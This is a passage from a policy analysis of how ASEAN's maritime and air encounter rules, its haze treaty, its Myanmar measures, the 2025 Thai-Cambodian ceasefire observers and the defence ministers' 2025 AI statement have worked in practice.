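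The code is more specific about threatening behaviour. A prudent commander should generally avoid aiming guns, missiles, torpedo tubes or fire-control radar at another ship or aircraft. Fire-control radar guides a weapon to its target, so a crew that detects it may have only seconds to decide whether an attack is coming. The code also discourages firing rockets or other objects towards the other side, shining lights into a ship's bridge or a cockpit, using lasers that could injure people or damage equipment, and staging mock attacks near ships.

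### What the defence ministers added

The air guidelines, published by Singapore's defence ministry (MINDEF) as *Guidelines for Air Military Encounters* (2018), apply much of this to aircraft. Pilots should identify themselves by radio, keep a safe separation and avoid closing on another aircraft at an uncontrolled speed. They should not stage mock attacks nearby, interfere with another aircraft's take-off or landing, or use "uncivil language or unfriendly physical gestures". Gestures matter because some interceptions take place at close range. Again, the guidelines give no minimum distance.

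The maritime guidelines, which ASEAN (2019) adopted in Bangkok, use the encounters code's communication procedures and add some other practices. Suppose a Malaysian frigate detects an unknown ship at night, far out in the South China Sea. An officer calls it in English on VHF channel 16, the usual calling channel. He addresses it as "unknown station", gives its position, course and speed so that its crew knows he means them, and adds his own call sign. The other ship, a Vietnamese frigate, should reply with its call sign and nationality. The two then agree on a working channel. The code leaves it to each captain whether to explain what he plans to do next.

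Both ships keep their distance, and neither points weapons or fire-control radar at the other. If neither feels threatened, the maritime guidelines encourage them to switch on transponders that broadcast their identity and position, and to hold a short exercise as they pass. If the Malaysian frigate sends up a surveillance drone, it counts as a naval aircraft and the same restraint applies. If the ships collide, their crews should concentrate on rescue, and neither may board the other ship without its explicit consent.

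If the Vietnamese frigate does not answer, the Malaysian captain can call again, stay clear and report to headquarters, but the naval symposium will not arbitrate disputes between its members. *CUES and Its Significance to Maritime Safety* (Zhao, 2014), a presentation from China's National Defence University, included this situation among three scenarios. It promised that China would "strictly abide" by the code, but offered no remedy for silence beyond an appeal to good attitudes.

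### Where the rules stop

Both sets of ASEAN guidelines apply only on or over the high seas. The maritime guidelines adopt the definitions in the law of the sea convention, UNCLOS, under which the high seas begin where exclusive economic zones end. Under that definition, the maritime guidelines would not apply anywhere in the Strait of Malacca or the Gulf of Thailand, which are too narrow to contain any high seas. The ministers may have meant all waters beyond the twelve-mile territorial sea, as naval officers often do, and UNCLOS does extend the high-seas freedoms of navigation and overflight to exclusive economic zones. On either reading, the guidelines exclude territorial seas.

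The encounters code does not specify where it applies. Le Mière described it as covering meetings beyond territorial waters, while a Pentagon spokesman quoted by MarineLink said it applied "regardless of any territorial claims". In the South China Sea, where governments dispute each other's territorial claims, the code can cover a ship under one reading but not the other.

None of the three texts covers coast guards, which are involved in most of the region's maritime incidents, as *Code for unplanned encounters at sea and its practical limitations* points out. Ong-Webb, Koh and Miranda (2017), in *Incident Prevention and Mitigation in the Asia Pacific Littorals*, identify the same gap and add China's maritime militia, fishing boats that work with its navy and coast guard. The paper also lists submarines as excluded, but the 2014 text does include them, although a submerged submarine is unlikely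 to be able to answer a radio call on channel 16.

In August 2025, a Chinese destroyer and a Chinese coast guard ship collided while chasing a Philippine coast guard vessel near Scarborough Shoal. The encounters code covers meetings between naval ships and aircraft, so it did not apply even to the destroyer's conduct towards the Philippine vessel. The maritime guidelines allow members to consider including coast guards, but only once the defence ministries have "finalized and tested" the guidelines among themselves. The United States and China promised in 2015 to develop similar norms for their coast guards, but had none six years later.

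### Partners, drills and hotlines

The eight partners in the ADMM-Plus, the wider defence ministers' meeting, have accepted some of these rules more fully than others. In October 2018 they and ASEAN reaffirmed their commitment to the encounters code. But they gave the air guidelines only "in-principle" support and said they would explore how to apply them, according to the *Joint Statement by the ADMM-Plus Defence Ministers on Practical Confidence-Building Measures* (2018). Any air force may already use the air guidelines. The maritime guidelines are for ASEAN's navies alone unless its defence ministers agree by consensus to extend them. The *Joint Statement by the ASEAN Defence Ministers' Meeting Plus (ADMM-PLUS)* (2025) mentioned neither the air nor the maritime guidelines.

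Navies began practising the encounters code almost at once. Ong-Webb and colleagues record drills between Chinese and Indonesian ships, and between American and Japanese ones, in June 2014. ASEAN's navies practised it with China's in a joint exercise in October 2018. In October 2025 Malaysia's defence minister said ASEAN would approve further maritime exercises with the United States, China, India and South Korea (The Star, *ADMM adopts Asean observer team, disaster protocol and AI defence statement*, 2025). He spoke of building trust and of forces working together, but the report does not link the exercises to the guidelines.

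ASEAN defence ministers also have a hotline, the ASEAN Direct Communications Infrastructure, which lets any two of them talk quickly and confidentially in an emergency. Brunei proposed it, according to The Diplomat (2019), and the ministers launched it in October 2017 (BusinessMirror, *Communications infrastructure boosts Asean defense and cooperation*, 2017). A 2019 ASEAN concept paper proposed extending it to the eight partners, and the ADMM-Plus welcomed the extension in June 2021. In April 2026, more than eight years after the launch, officials were still discussing the terms of reference, cost-sharing and procurement for the hotline's second phase (Daily Tribune, *Philippines co-chairs ASEAN meeting on defense communications system*, 2026). Published accounts describe meetings and plans, but no minister using the hotline in a crisis. ASEAN and China also adopted guidelines in 2016 for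 a separate hotline between senior foreign ministry officials.

### Use and disregard

The best-documented use of the encounters code took place in February 2015, between the American ship *Fort Worth* and a Chinese frigate, the *Hengshui*. *USS Fort Worth Conducts Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea* (Dempsey, 2015) described the encounter as practice. According to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command, Admiral Michelle Howard, the US Navy's second-ranking officer, cited *Fort Worth*'s meeting with a Chinese warship as evidence that the code was a success. This is thin evidence, because the US Navy had helped to create the code and was judging it after one year. But encounters that go well rarely make the news, so the public record probably understates how often crews follow the code.

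The failures are easier to find. In September 2018, a Chinese destroyer came within about 45 yards of the American destroyer *Decatur* near a Chinese-held reef in the Spratlys, although both navies had approved the encounters code. In February 2025, a Chinese fighter released flares close to an Australian patrol aircraft over the South China Sea, the kind of act the air guidelines advise against. Both times, China said the foreigners had entered its waters or airspace without permission. Both confrontations were also deliberate, while the code covers ships that meet "casually or unexpectedly" and the air guidelines apply in principle to unintentional encounters, though one annex also deals with planes sent to identify or escort another aircraft.

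Zhou, an honorary fellow of a Chinese military research centre, compares the code to the 1972 US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea. In 1985 the US navy secretary said that incidents were far less frequent than in the 1960s. Better relations in the 1970s may explain some of that, but the two navies also met every year to review incidents, which ASEAN's texts do not provide for. China and the United States hold similar reviews. In Hawaii in May 2026, they assessed how both sides had applied their bilateral rules for encounters since the previous year's talks, according to The Standard's *Chinese US militaries hold candid talks on air and maritime safety*.

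ASEAN's navy chiefs report to the ministers, through a working group and senior officials, on how members are carrying out the maritime guidelines. But the guidelines do not provide for anyone to examine a particular incident.

### Uncrewed ships and aircraft

All three texts define aircraft to include uncrewed ones, so the rules against mock attacks and flares apply to drones as well as to fighters.

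Uncrewed ships are harder to classify. *Changing Tides in Maritime Warfare* (2025), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), reports that a growing number of states are developing them for military use, and that the US Navy planned to spend $2.2 billion on surface craft alone between 2021 and 2025. The maritime guidelines take their definition of a warship from UNCLOS, which requires an officer in command and a crew under military discipline. A drone boat has no crew on board, but it might still qualify as a "naval auxiliary", which the encounters code defines as a vessel, other than a warship, that the armed forces own or exclusively control. That depends on whether a small uncrewed craft is a "vessel", which neither text settles.

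The procedures also depend on somebody answering the radio. An operator ashore could answer for a remotely controlled boat as long as the link holds. If the link fails and the boat carries on by itself, nobody can reply on channel 16 or explain its next turn. The air guidelines similarly rely on the aircraft's commander to judge whether another plane is a threat, but they do not specify who the commander is when software flies the aircraft.

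As of November 2025, there was no public evidence that ASEAN's defence ministers had updated either set of guidelines for uncrewed craft. Amending them would require only the ministers' consensus, not ratification. The Australian Naval Institute reports that the naval symposium adopted a newer version of the encounters code in April 2024 and that its members discussed setting up a research group on uncrewed systems. The institute's account does not suggest that the new version contains rules for such systems. The French Navy was due to host the next symposium in 2026.

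### Why defence ministries could agree

ASEAN's defence ministers promised in 2015 to work out protocols for encounters at sea and had them four years later, while ASEAN and China have been discussing a South China Sea code since the 1990s. This comparison slightly overstates the ministries' speed, because they built on a naval code that took twenty years from proposal to approval. They were still faster, and the content of the texts explains much of the difference.

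Most of the rules concern radio channels, signals and safe handling. Ong-Webb and colleagues describe the encounters code as largely a formal version of existing practice among several navies. No country had to give up ships or weapons. Captains also want to avoid collisions that could kill their crews, even when their governments are quarrelling.

The maritime guidelines are "without prejudice" to members' positions in maritime and airspace disputes, so a Vietnamese captain who identifies himself to a Malaysian one concedes nothing about who owns a reef. The South China Sea negotiators cannot easily avoid territorial disputes, because a code limiting construction or oil drilling has to identify the waters where the limits apply.

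Legal status also mattered. China's change of mind between 2012 and 2014 is the clearest evidence that governments will accept a text as non-binding after refusing it as possible law. The maritime guidelines go further than most voluntary texts by stating that they create no "international obligation or commitment". ASEAN's ministers also wrote both sets of guidelines without China, so they did not need its agreement.

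These reasons suggest that the rules will work best against accidents and will do much less to restrain a government that wants to frighten the other side.

### The five tests

| Test | The 2018 and 2019 guidelines | The encounters code, as ASEAN and China apply it |
|---|---|---|
| Is it law? | No | No |
| Is it precise? | Partly. They list dangerous acts but set no distances | Partly. It specifies radio channels and the wording of calls, but no distances |
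| Who checks? | Navy chiefs report on the maritime guidelines, and nobody investigates incidents | Each navy for itself |
| What follows a breach? | Nothing | Nothing, and the naval symposium will not arbitrate |
| Have the states that matter most accepted it? | Partly. All ASEAN members adopted both, but the partners support only the air guidelines, and only in principle | Yes for navies, including those of China and the United States. Coast guards remain outside |

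Technical rules can be binding. The 1972 convention on preventing collisions at sea is a treaty that almost every seafaring state has accepted. It covers coast guard ships and warships, in territorial seas and on the high seas, and the encounters code leaves it fully in force. In their 2016 award, the South China Sea arbitrators found that Chinese government ships had broken the convention's rules near Scarborough Shoal in 2012. They could not have made that finding under the encounters code, because it covers only navies and has no procedure for judging a breach.

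## How ASEAN has responded when members broke commitments

Indonesia's forest fires, Myanmar's coup and the border war between Thailand and Cambodia offer more evidence of how ASEAN's governments respond to a breach too visible to ignore than encounters between ships and aircraft, which offer little. In each case governments had made written promises, and the whole region could see whether they kept them.

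### Smoke from Indonesia

In the dry season, farmers and plantation companies on Sumatra and Borneo clear land by burning it. Much of the land is drained peat, which can smoulder for weeks, and the wind carries the smoke to Singapore and Malaysia. After disastrous fires in 1997 and 1998, ASEAN's members signed the ASEAN Agreement on Transboundary Haze Pollution in June 2002. Like the 1995 nuclear treaty, it could take effect before every signatory had ratified it, and it did so in November 2003, after six had ratified. Indonesia, where most of the smoke comes from, was not one of them. Its parliament approved the agreement in September 2014, and Indonesia became a party early the next year.

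The low threshold kept Indonesia from blocking the treaty, but it also meant the treaty was in force for eleven years without binding Indonesia, the main source of the haze. In June 2013, Singapore's pollution index reached a record 401 (anything above 300 is hazardous). Indonesia's president, Susilo Bambang Yudhoyono, apologised to Singapore and Malaysia, but his country had not breached the agreement because it had not yet ratified it.

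The ASEAN Agreement on Transboundary Haze Pollution requires parties to cooperate in preventing and monitoring fires, to pass the necessary laws, and to respond promptly when a neighbour asks about smoke from their territory. It sets no limit on the smoke. Foreign firefighters may enter only with the host's consent. The agreement has no penalty clause, and parties settle disputes by consultation or negotiation.

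Indonesia's first fire season as a party to ASEAN's haze treaty was one of its worst. In 2015, about 2.6 million hectares burned, which the World Bank estimated cost Indonesia $16 billion. Researchers at Harvard and Columbia estimated that the smoke caused about 100,000 early deaths in Indonesia, Malaysia and Singapore. Few people would call that compliance, but Indonesia could point to its fire crews and its prosecutions of landowners, because the treaty requires parties to take measures against haze and doesn't require them to achieve clean air.

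The smoke returned in 2023, when an El Niño dried out Indonesia's islands and more than a million hectares burned. Air in parts of Malaysia became unhealthy, and Malaysia's environment minister wrote to his Indonesian counterpart, Siti Nurbaya Bakar, who denied that any smoke had crossed the border. A meteorological centre in Singapore, set up by ASEAN's members, publishes satellite maps of fires and smoke, but nobody had the job of using that data to decide whether Indonesia had done enough.

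Indonesia has therefore faced no penalty under the agreement. Singapore passed its own law in 2014, which lets it fine companies up to S$2 million for causing haze from abroad, but it prosecuted no one under the law in the first decade. No fire season from 2016 to 2023 was as severe as 2015's, and Indonesia restricted new clearing of peatland in those years, probably more because of its own losses than because of the treaty. Ministers from the countries most affected still meet, and held their twenty-seventh session in July 2026, according to the Centre for International Law's *ASEAN News Update July 2026* (2026).

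### Myanmar's place at the summit

Myanmar's military overthrew the elected government of Aung San Suu Kyi on 1 February 2021. On 24 April, ASEAN's leaders met in Jakarta with the coup leader, Min Aung Hlaing, and published a Five-Point Consensus. It called for an immediate end to violence, dialogue among all parties, mediation by an envoy of the ASEAN chair, humanitarian aid through ASEAN, and a visit by the envoy to meet them. It was a political text that nobody ratified. Within days, Myanmar's military government described the points as suggestions that it would consider once the country was stable.

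That October the envoy, Erywan Yusof of Brunei, put off his visit because the military would not let him meet Suu Kyi. The foreign ministers held an emergency meeting on 15 October. Brunei, then the chair, announced afterwards that there was no consensus for a political representative of Myanmar to attend the coming summit, and that ASEAN would invite a non-political one instead.

That wording reversed the usual effect of consensus. Normally a government accused of something can block a decision against it. Here the chair treated Myanmar's attendance as needing agreement, so a few objections were enough to exclude Min Aung Hlaing despite Myanmar's own objection. His government protested that the decision broke ASEAN's rules and refused for more than two years to send an official in his place.

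ASEAN added a second penalty in September 2023, when its leaders gave Myanmar's 2026 turn as chair to the Philippines. Neither penalty affected Myanmar's membership. The bar covers summits and foreign ministers' meetings, and when the leaders renewed it in October 2025, they repeated that the crisis "should not affect" ASEAN's decision-making (ASEAN (2025)). Myanmar's officials kept working in many other ASEAN bodies. Myanmar also contributed to the ASEAN group that toured the Thai side of the Cambodian border in August 2025 to check on the ceasefire, according to IntelliNews' *ASEAN observers monitor Thailand–Cambodia border following ceasefire pact*.

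The exclusion did not stop the violence. In July 2022, the military executed four opponents, including a former member of parliament, although Hun Sen, Cambodia's prime minister and that year's ASEAN chair, had personally asked it not to. The UN estimates that the civil war has killed 100,000 people, according to Reuters' *ASEAN keeps Myanmar restrictions but opens path to political return* (2026). *UN chief warns vs appeasement as ASEAN plans to gradually readmit Myanmar* (Oliquino, 2026) reports a UN figure of 8,122, which covers only civilians killed since the coup. ASEAN's leaders reviewed the five points in October 2025 and found a lack of substantive progress. Aid is a partial exception, since ASEAN's disaster centre has kept deliveries going, though in May 2026 ASEAN was still urging all parties to let them through safely and without discrimination.

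Myanmar's military held elections at the end of 2025, and Min Aung Hlaing became president. ASEAN's leaders had insisted on an end to the violence and a political dialogue before any vote. At Cebu in May 2026 they refused to recognise the result and asked for access to Suu Kyi (Gregory 2026, *ASEAN Summit warns no progress on Myanmar as humanitarian crisis worsens*). But several members, led by Thailand, were already building up their own contacts with the new government.

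On 15 November 2026, in Manila, ASEAN leaders kept the bar on Myanmar's political representation. Only a foreign ministry director-general represented the country at the summit. If Myanmar makes "sustained and concrete progress" on the Five-Point Consensus, ASEAN "may consider" restoring its political representation step by step. The leaders also encouraged individual members to engage with all sides in Myanmar, in consultation with the chair. Lazaro, the Philippine foreign secretary, told reporters that ASEAN would monitor how Myanmar tackles the problem, which is what it means by a "progress-based approach" (Millenas, 2026, *ASEAN sets conditions for Myanmar's return to summit*).

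The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, warned the next day that engagement must not become "appeasement". He had reason to worry, because the decision contains no measure of progress. The foreign ministers had proposed benchmarks in July, and Huynh, Lin and Fong (2026), in *ASEAN's Convening Power Meets Its Delivery Test*, thought the plan's relevance would depend on tying members' separate contacts to measurable results. Without that link, Thailand and others can give Myanmar's government most of what it wants through bilateral dealings, so the summit seat will matter less each year.

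ASEAN's leaders have withheld Myanmar's seat at their summits for five years, and the military has preferred to go on fighting, although the government plainly wants the seat back. If restoring it takes consensus, any one member can hold out for real change, which is some reason for hope. But Myanmar's military-aligned parliament now calls ASEAN's five-point peace plan interference in the country's internal affairs, even though Min Aung Hlaing attended the meeting where ASEAN's leaders agreed on it.

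### Thailand and Cambodia: from July to October 2025

Thailand and Cambodia are both parties to the Treaty of Amity, but they have never fully marked their 800-kilometre border. The International Court of Justice awarded the temple of Preah Vihear to Cambodia in 1962, but other stretches remain in dispute, and the two armies fought over the area around the temple between 2008 and 2011.

In February 2011, ASEAN's foreign ministers agreed in Jakarta to send unarmed Indonesian observers to monitor a ceasefire between Cambodia and Thailand. The Phnom Penh Post's *Cambodia accepts military observers* reported that Cambodia accepted the terms and offered to receive the observers even if Thailand refused. Thailand's army did not want them. That July, the International Court of Justice ordered both countries to give ASEAN's observers access, but the observers never went.

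A soldier's death in a skirmish in May 2025 revived the border dispute between Cambodia and Thailand. Heavy fighting began early on 24 July near the temple of Ta Muen Thom, in one of four areas where the two countries have not marked the border. Both governments claimed self-defence. In *At Least a Dozen Killed as Fighting Erupts Along Cambodia-Thailand Border*, written for the International Crisis Group, Wheeler counted at least eleven civilians and one soldier dead in Thailand at the outset. Cambodia had not yet released any figures.

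Anwar Ibrahim, Malaysia's prime minister and ASEAN's chair, offered to mediate. On 26 July President Donald Trump called both governments and warned that he would make no trade deal with either while they fought. Both faced American tariffs of 36% from 1 August. On 28 July their leaders met in Putrajaya at Anwar's invitation and agreed to a ceasefire from midnight. The United States ultimately imposed a 19% tariff on both countries.

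Under the Thai-Cambodian ceasefire, local commanders were to talk the next morning, and the two countries' General Border Committee, chaired by their defence ministers, was to meet a week later. Malaysia was to coordinate observers, according to The Nation's *ASEAN chair deploys observer team to monitor Thai-Cambodian ceasefire* (2025). The committee agreed on terms in Kuala Lumpur on 7 August, with American and Chinese officials watching. The first observers would be ASEAN defence attachés already posted to Bangkok and Phnom Penh, and neither group would cross the border, according to Thailand's Nattaphon Narkphanit in The Jakarta Post's *Cambodia and Thailand agree to ASEAN observers to ensure ceasefire holds* (2025).

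### The Kuala Lumpur accord and its collapse

On 26 October 2025, Prime Ministers Hun Manet of Cambodia and Anutin Charnvirakul of Thailand signed a joint declaration at the ASEAN summit in Kuala Lumpur, with Trump and Anwar as witnesses. The *Joint Declaration by the Prime Minister of the Kingdom of Cambodia* (White House, 2025) commits both countries to withdraw heavy weapons from the border while an ASEAN Observer Team observes, to clear mines together, and to stop spreading false information about each other. Thailand agreed to release its prisoners of war "promptly". The two governments had yet to finish the step-by-step plan that the withdrawal required.

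The declaration did not require either side to accept the observers' findings, and it did not set out what would happen if one side stopped complying. Both omissions mattered within two weeks, when a landmine wounded Thai soldiers in Sisaket province on 10 November and Thailand suspended the accord. Two days later the armies exchanged fire, and Cambodia reported a civilian death. Thailand cancelled the prisoners' release the same day, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

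Thailand presented evidence on 17 November that the mines were new. Cambodia insisted they were left over from earlier wars. Experts could have resolved this by examining the mines. The answer determined who had broken the accord first, since both countries belong to the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines. But the two governments had not agreed in advance whose findings would be final.

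Washington responded faster than ASEAN. According to Quitzon and Poling in *The Latest on Southeast Asia*, the United States put trade talks with Thailand on hold, and a day later Bangkok announced that they were back on after a call between Trump and Anutin. Anutin seemed confident that the Americans would keep trade separate from the ceasefire. If he was right, the trade threat that had helped end the fighting in July was no longer very effective.

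Full-scale fighting resumed after an exchange of fire on 7 December, and each government blamed the other. Within three days it had spread to at least sixteen places between the Gulf of Thailand and the Lao frontier, according to Wheeler's *Ceasefire Collapses as Heavy Fighting Erupts along Cambodia-Thailand Border*. Trump announced on 12 December that the two governments had agreed to stop, but the fighting continued for another two weeks. The December fighting killed around 50 people and displaced more than a million, according to the AFP news agency's count in The Star's *Asean supports immediate ceasefire agreed by Cambodia and Thailand* (2025).

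ASEAN's foreign ministers held a special meeting in Kuala Lumpur on 22 December, fifteen days after the fighting resumed. They heard from both governments and received a briefing from the observers. In their statement (ASEAN, 2025), the ministers urged "maximum restraint" and recalled the promises both sides had made. They did not report any of the observers' findings or say who was at fault.

Five days later, the two defence ministers signed a ceasefire at a border crossing. The Government of Thailand's *Thailand and Cambodia Sign Joint Statement Agreeing to Immediate Ceasefire* lists its sixteen points, some of which are specific. The truce began at noon that day and covered "all types of weapons". Thailand agreed to return eighteen captured soldiers once the truce had held for 72 hours, and returned them at the end of the month. Other points are harder to apply. Both sides promised not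 to increase their forces along the border, but the text doesn't state how many were already there. They also promised not to build fortifications "beyond their own side", but they disagree about where the border lies.

### What the observers can and cannot do

The observer team is the closest ASEAN has come to putting an inspectorate in the field between two members. After the August attachés, Malaysia flew ten officers to Cambodia, six of its own and two each from Indonesia and the Philippines. Cambodia had invited them for three months, but Thailand had not yet agreed to receive them, according to ADJ's *10-Man ASEAN Observer Team In Cambodia To Monitor Ceasefire*. The officers were unarmed and had four-wheel-drive vehicles and radios for their patrols.

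The Kuala Lumpur accord formalised the ASEAN observer team through terms of reference that the Thai and Cambodian prime ministers signed. Malaysia's armed forces chief listed four action plans for the team to oversee, including demining and the repositioning of weapons, according to The Sun Malaysia's *ASEAN observer team monitors Thailand-Cambodia peace plan* (2025). The Star reported that ASEAN's defence ministers had both the team and a statement on artificial intelligence on the agenda of the same meeting. The December ceasefire then gave the team the role of "verifying and ensuring" that both sides carried out every measure.

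The observer team was too small to ensure compliance and has no power to enforce anything. Thirteen observers toured the Thai side on 25 June 2026, or about one for every 60 kilometres of border if spread along all of it. Hosts choose much of what observers see. Thai officials briefed them on mines and rocket fire, and Cambodian officials showed observers a damaged temple. In Cambodia, a military liaison group arranges the team's trips to the border. Analysts told Beltran (2026), in *Asean monitors*, that each government could use the visits to support its own propaganda.

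The mission has nevertheless lasted. Malaysia handed leadership to the Philippines on 30 April 2026, and Philippine commodore Glenn Dizon arrived in Phnom Penh the following week, according to Cambodia's state news agency, AKP (Nika, 2026, *New Head of Mission of ASEAN Observer Team Arrives in Cambodia*). Two Vietnamese officers joined in October (AKP, 2026, *Two Vietnamese Military Officers Join ASEAN Observer Team in Cambodia*), and the team was still visiting the border in early November (Hernández Solano, 2026, *Observadores de Asean verifican frontera tailandesa-camboyana*). Thailand kept ASEAN's observers out altogether in 2011, so this is a real change in what a member will accept on its own soil.

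It is hard to judge whether the observers have helped keep the peace. They were present in November and December 2025 but could not prevent the truce from collapsing. The truce has held since then, perhaps because both armies are tired or because a patrol from a neighbouring country makes commanders hesitate. Cambodia, which is militarily weaker and has more to gain from witnesses, keeps asking for the observers to have a stronger mandate.

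By late 2026 Thailand and Cambodia had a ceasefire but had made little further progress. RANE's *Thailand and Cambodia Maintain an Uneasy Ceasefire* (2026) described stalled talks on land and sea borders, troops still deployed forward, and a continuing risk of accidental escalation. On 29 July, a Thai soldier surveying the ground lost a foot to a mine, becoming the thirteenth to lose a limb since the conflict began. In October, Cambodia's defence ministry accused Thailand of placing shipping containers and barbed wire and digging trenches near the An Ses crossing, and of keeping 1,114 civilians from their homes (AKP's *AOT-KH Visits An Ses Border Area to Observe Post-Ceasefire Situation* (2026)). The observers who visited that day have not publicly confirmed or rejected the accusation.

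### Armed drones between two members

The Thai and Cambodian armies both appear to have used armed drones in this war. *Thailand-Cambodia conflict*, by Majumdar and Grevatt for the defence publisher Janes, reported that each accused the other on 9 December 2025 of attacking with loitering munitions, drones that circle an area until they find a target and then crash into it. An accusation by an enemy is weak evidence, but Thailand has also described its own attacks. A video published with Beltran's article shows what the Thai military called drone strikes on a bunker and a casino along the border. *Thailand Unleashes Armed Drones on Cambodia*, from the trade site Defence Security Asia, described footage released by the Thai army of Thai-built drones dropping mortar bombs on Cambodian positions.

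The evidence about Cambodia comes mostly from Thailand. Thai officers examined wreckage on their territory and concluded that Cambodia had used first-person-view drones of the kind common in Ukraine, which a pilot steers into the target by watching a video feed (The Nation). They also suspected foreign pilots, partly because they had intercepted radio traffic in English. *Drone Warfare and Escalation Risks on the Thailand*, an analysis by the British think tank BISI, found little firm evidence of foreign involvement but suggested that Cambodia's operators were becoming more professional.

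Pilots' radio conversations also suggest that people were choosing the targets. None of these accounts establishes that either army used an autonomous weapon. However, some loitering munitions can pick their own targets, and the wreckage may not show whether a particular one did.

The December truce covers all types of weapons, including drones, and bars military activity in the other side's airspace. Observers on the ground can photograph a crater and collect fragments, but they have no access to a drone's software or flight records, so they could not determine whether a person had approved a strike.

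### The pressure came from outside as well as from the chair

ASEAN's statement of 22 December thanked both Anwar and Trump and noted the "active participation" of ASEAN's members and China. Anwar provided a place to meet, a reason to meet that neither side found humiliating, and officers from neighbouring armies to watch the border, while Trump had tariffs as leverage. China, which has close ties with both armies, sent officials to the talks and an envoy to both capitals in December.

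US tariff pressure, with ASEAN only providing the setting, seems to explain the July ceasefire better than the December truce. In July, the two sides stopped fighting within two days of Trump's calls. Neither Washington nor ASEAN could make the October accord survive its first serious incident. In December, the armies ignored a ceasefire that Trump announced, and the truce that held came from their own border committee after the ASEAN ministers' meeting. By then, battlefield results and exhaustion probably mattered more than any mediator.

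The conflict between Thailand and Cambodia killed and displaced many people, but ASEAN penalized neither country. Both kept their seats at every meeting, and Thailand remains in line to chair ASEAN in 2028.

### How the broken commitments score

| Test | 2002 haze agreement | Five-Point Consensus on Myanmar | Thai-Cambodian accord and ceasefire of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it law? | Yes, and for Indonesia since 2015 | No | Arguable. Leaders and ministers signed, without ratification |
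| Is it precise? | Barely. It sets no limit on smoke | Partly. "Immediate" is clear, "constructive dialogue" is not | Partly. Times are exact, but troop numbers and the border are not |
| Who checks? | Satellites track the smoke, and nobody rules on it | The leaders, at each summit | Unarmed observers, where the host takes them |
| What follows a breach? | Consultation | Loss of political seats at summits and foreign ministers' meetings | Nothing in the texts |
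| Have the states that matter most accepted it? | Yes, after a long delay | Min Aung Hlaing attended, then backed away | Yes, both |

ASEAN imposed its one real penalty over a non-binding text, and none over a ratified treaty. Politics mattered more than legal form, and Myanmar was an easier target than the others. Its generals had jailed an elected government, and a summit photograph with them would have embarrassed ASEAN in front of its Western partners. Indonesia was harder to punish because it is the largest member and hosts the Secretariat. In the border war, barring one government would have meant taking sides, and barring both would have kept them out of the meetings where they were supposed to talk.

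### Measures ASEAN has used and measures it has not

Withholding a seat suited ASEAN because no member had to stop trading with Myanmar or send anyone there. The chair only had to leave a name off the guest list. But the measure hurts only a government that values the seat more than what it would have to give up to regain it.

Observers and mediation by the ASEAN chair both depend on consent throughout. Cambodia could invite ten officers without Thailand, but nobody could post them on the Thai side until Thailand agreed. Observers and mediation therefore work poorly against a government that wants to hide something. They work better when two governments both want to stop fighting but do not trust each other, which has roughly been the situation on the Thai-Cambodian border in 2026.

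ASEAN has never imposed economic sanctions or an arms embargo on a member, and a UN vote on Myanmar shows why it would struggle to. In June 2021, the General Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution calling on all states to prevent the flow of arms into the country. Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore and Vietnam voted in favour, while Brunei, Cambodia, Laos and Thailand abstained. Myanmar's own ambassador, who had stayed loyal to the elected government, also voted in favour. Under consensus, any of the four that abstained could have stopped ASEAN from adopting even a non-binding measure like this one.

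ASEAN has never submitted a member's conduct to judgment. The High Council has never heard a dispute, and cases go to other courts or are not judged at all. The Gambia, in West Africa, took Myanmar to the International Court of Justice in 2019 over its treatment of the Rohingya minority. Cambodia turned to the same court in June 2025 over its border with Thailand, which does not accept the court's jurisdiction. Timor-Leste, ASEAN's newest member, has gone further than any of the older members, with a war crimes case over Myanmar in its own courts. The Centre for International Law lists the case among July's news as a test of non-interference.

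ASEAN has never expelled a member, and its Charter does not mention expulsion. General treaty law allows something close to it. When one party commits a material breach, the others may unanimously agree to suspend the treaty in their relations with it, and the state in breach has no vote. Ten members could therefore try to suspend the Charter in their relations with the eleventh without its consent, although it would probably reply that the Charter sends serious breaches to the Summit, where it has a seat. Nobody has tested the argument, because the other members have never all agreed on a case.

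## The defence ministers' 2025 statement on artificial intelligence

The defence ministers of what were then ASEAN's ten member states adopted a joint statement on cooperation over AI in the defence sector on 26 February 2025, at a retreat in Penang, Malaysia. Thailand and Cambodia both joined in adopting it, five months before they began shelling each other in July. The statement is barely three pages long, and the ministers do not appear to have adopted another text on the subject since.

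### A frank preamble

The statement, which ASEAN (2025) published in full, has thirteen introductory paragraphs and four commitments. The ministers were much franker in the introduction than in the commitments. They named four dangers of military AI: "an arms race, miscalculation, overdependence and lowering the threshold for conflict". Miscalculation might mean that software reports a fishing fleet as an attack and a commander believes it. The threshold for conflict falls if a government that would hesitate to send pilots is willing to send drones.

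The ministers also noted that their own defence establishments are putting AI into military applications. The ministers in Penang were writing about equipment their forces were already acquiring, unlike the signatories of the 1995 nuclear treaty.

The statement's opening paragraphs nevertheless place AI among "non-traditional security challenges", a term that usually covers dangers such as piracy, terrorism and natural disasters. Neighbouring states can face these dangers together, whereas in an arms race they threaten one another.

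The ministers recognised a need for safeguards, including "measures that relate to human judgement and control over the use of ...". This is as close as they came to the international argument over autonomous weapons. American policy since 2012 has called for "appropriate levels of human judgment", while most governments that want a treaty ask for human control. The ministers avoided taking a side by using both terms. The phrase "relate to" is also loose, since it would cover a manual that tells operators when they may leave a drone on automatic, whatever the manual permits. The passage is in the preamble, where governments explain why they are acting, so it doesn't commit them to any particular safeguard.

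The safeguards are to be consistent with members' "respective obligations" under international law, and those obligations differ. All members except Indonesia, Malaysia, Myanmar, Singapore and Thailand have joined the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions that requires its parties to check whether a new weapon would be lawful to use.

The ministers "welcomed" ASEAN's civilian work on AI but only "noted" the UN General Assembly's 2024 resolution on AI in the military domain, a verb that does not imply support.

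### Promote, promote, develop, encourage

Two of the four commitments begin with "promote", one with "develop" and one with "encourage". Outsiders would find it hard to measure compliance with any of them, since even one seminar a year counts as promoting something.

The ministers promised to promote the responsible use of AI, as well as cooperation that raises members' technological capabilities and narrows the gaps between them. They also promised to develop shared knowledge through ASEAN's military cyber bodies. The expert working groups of the ADMM-Plus, where ASEAN's officers meet those of the eight partners, would be encouraged to take up AI "where appropriate".

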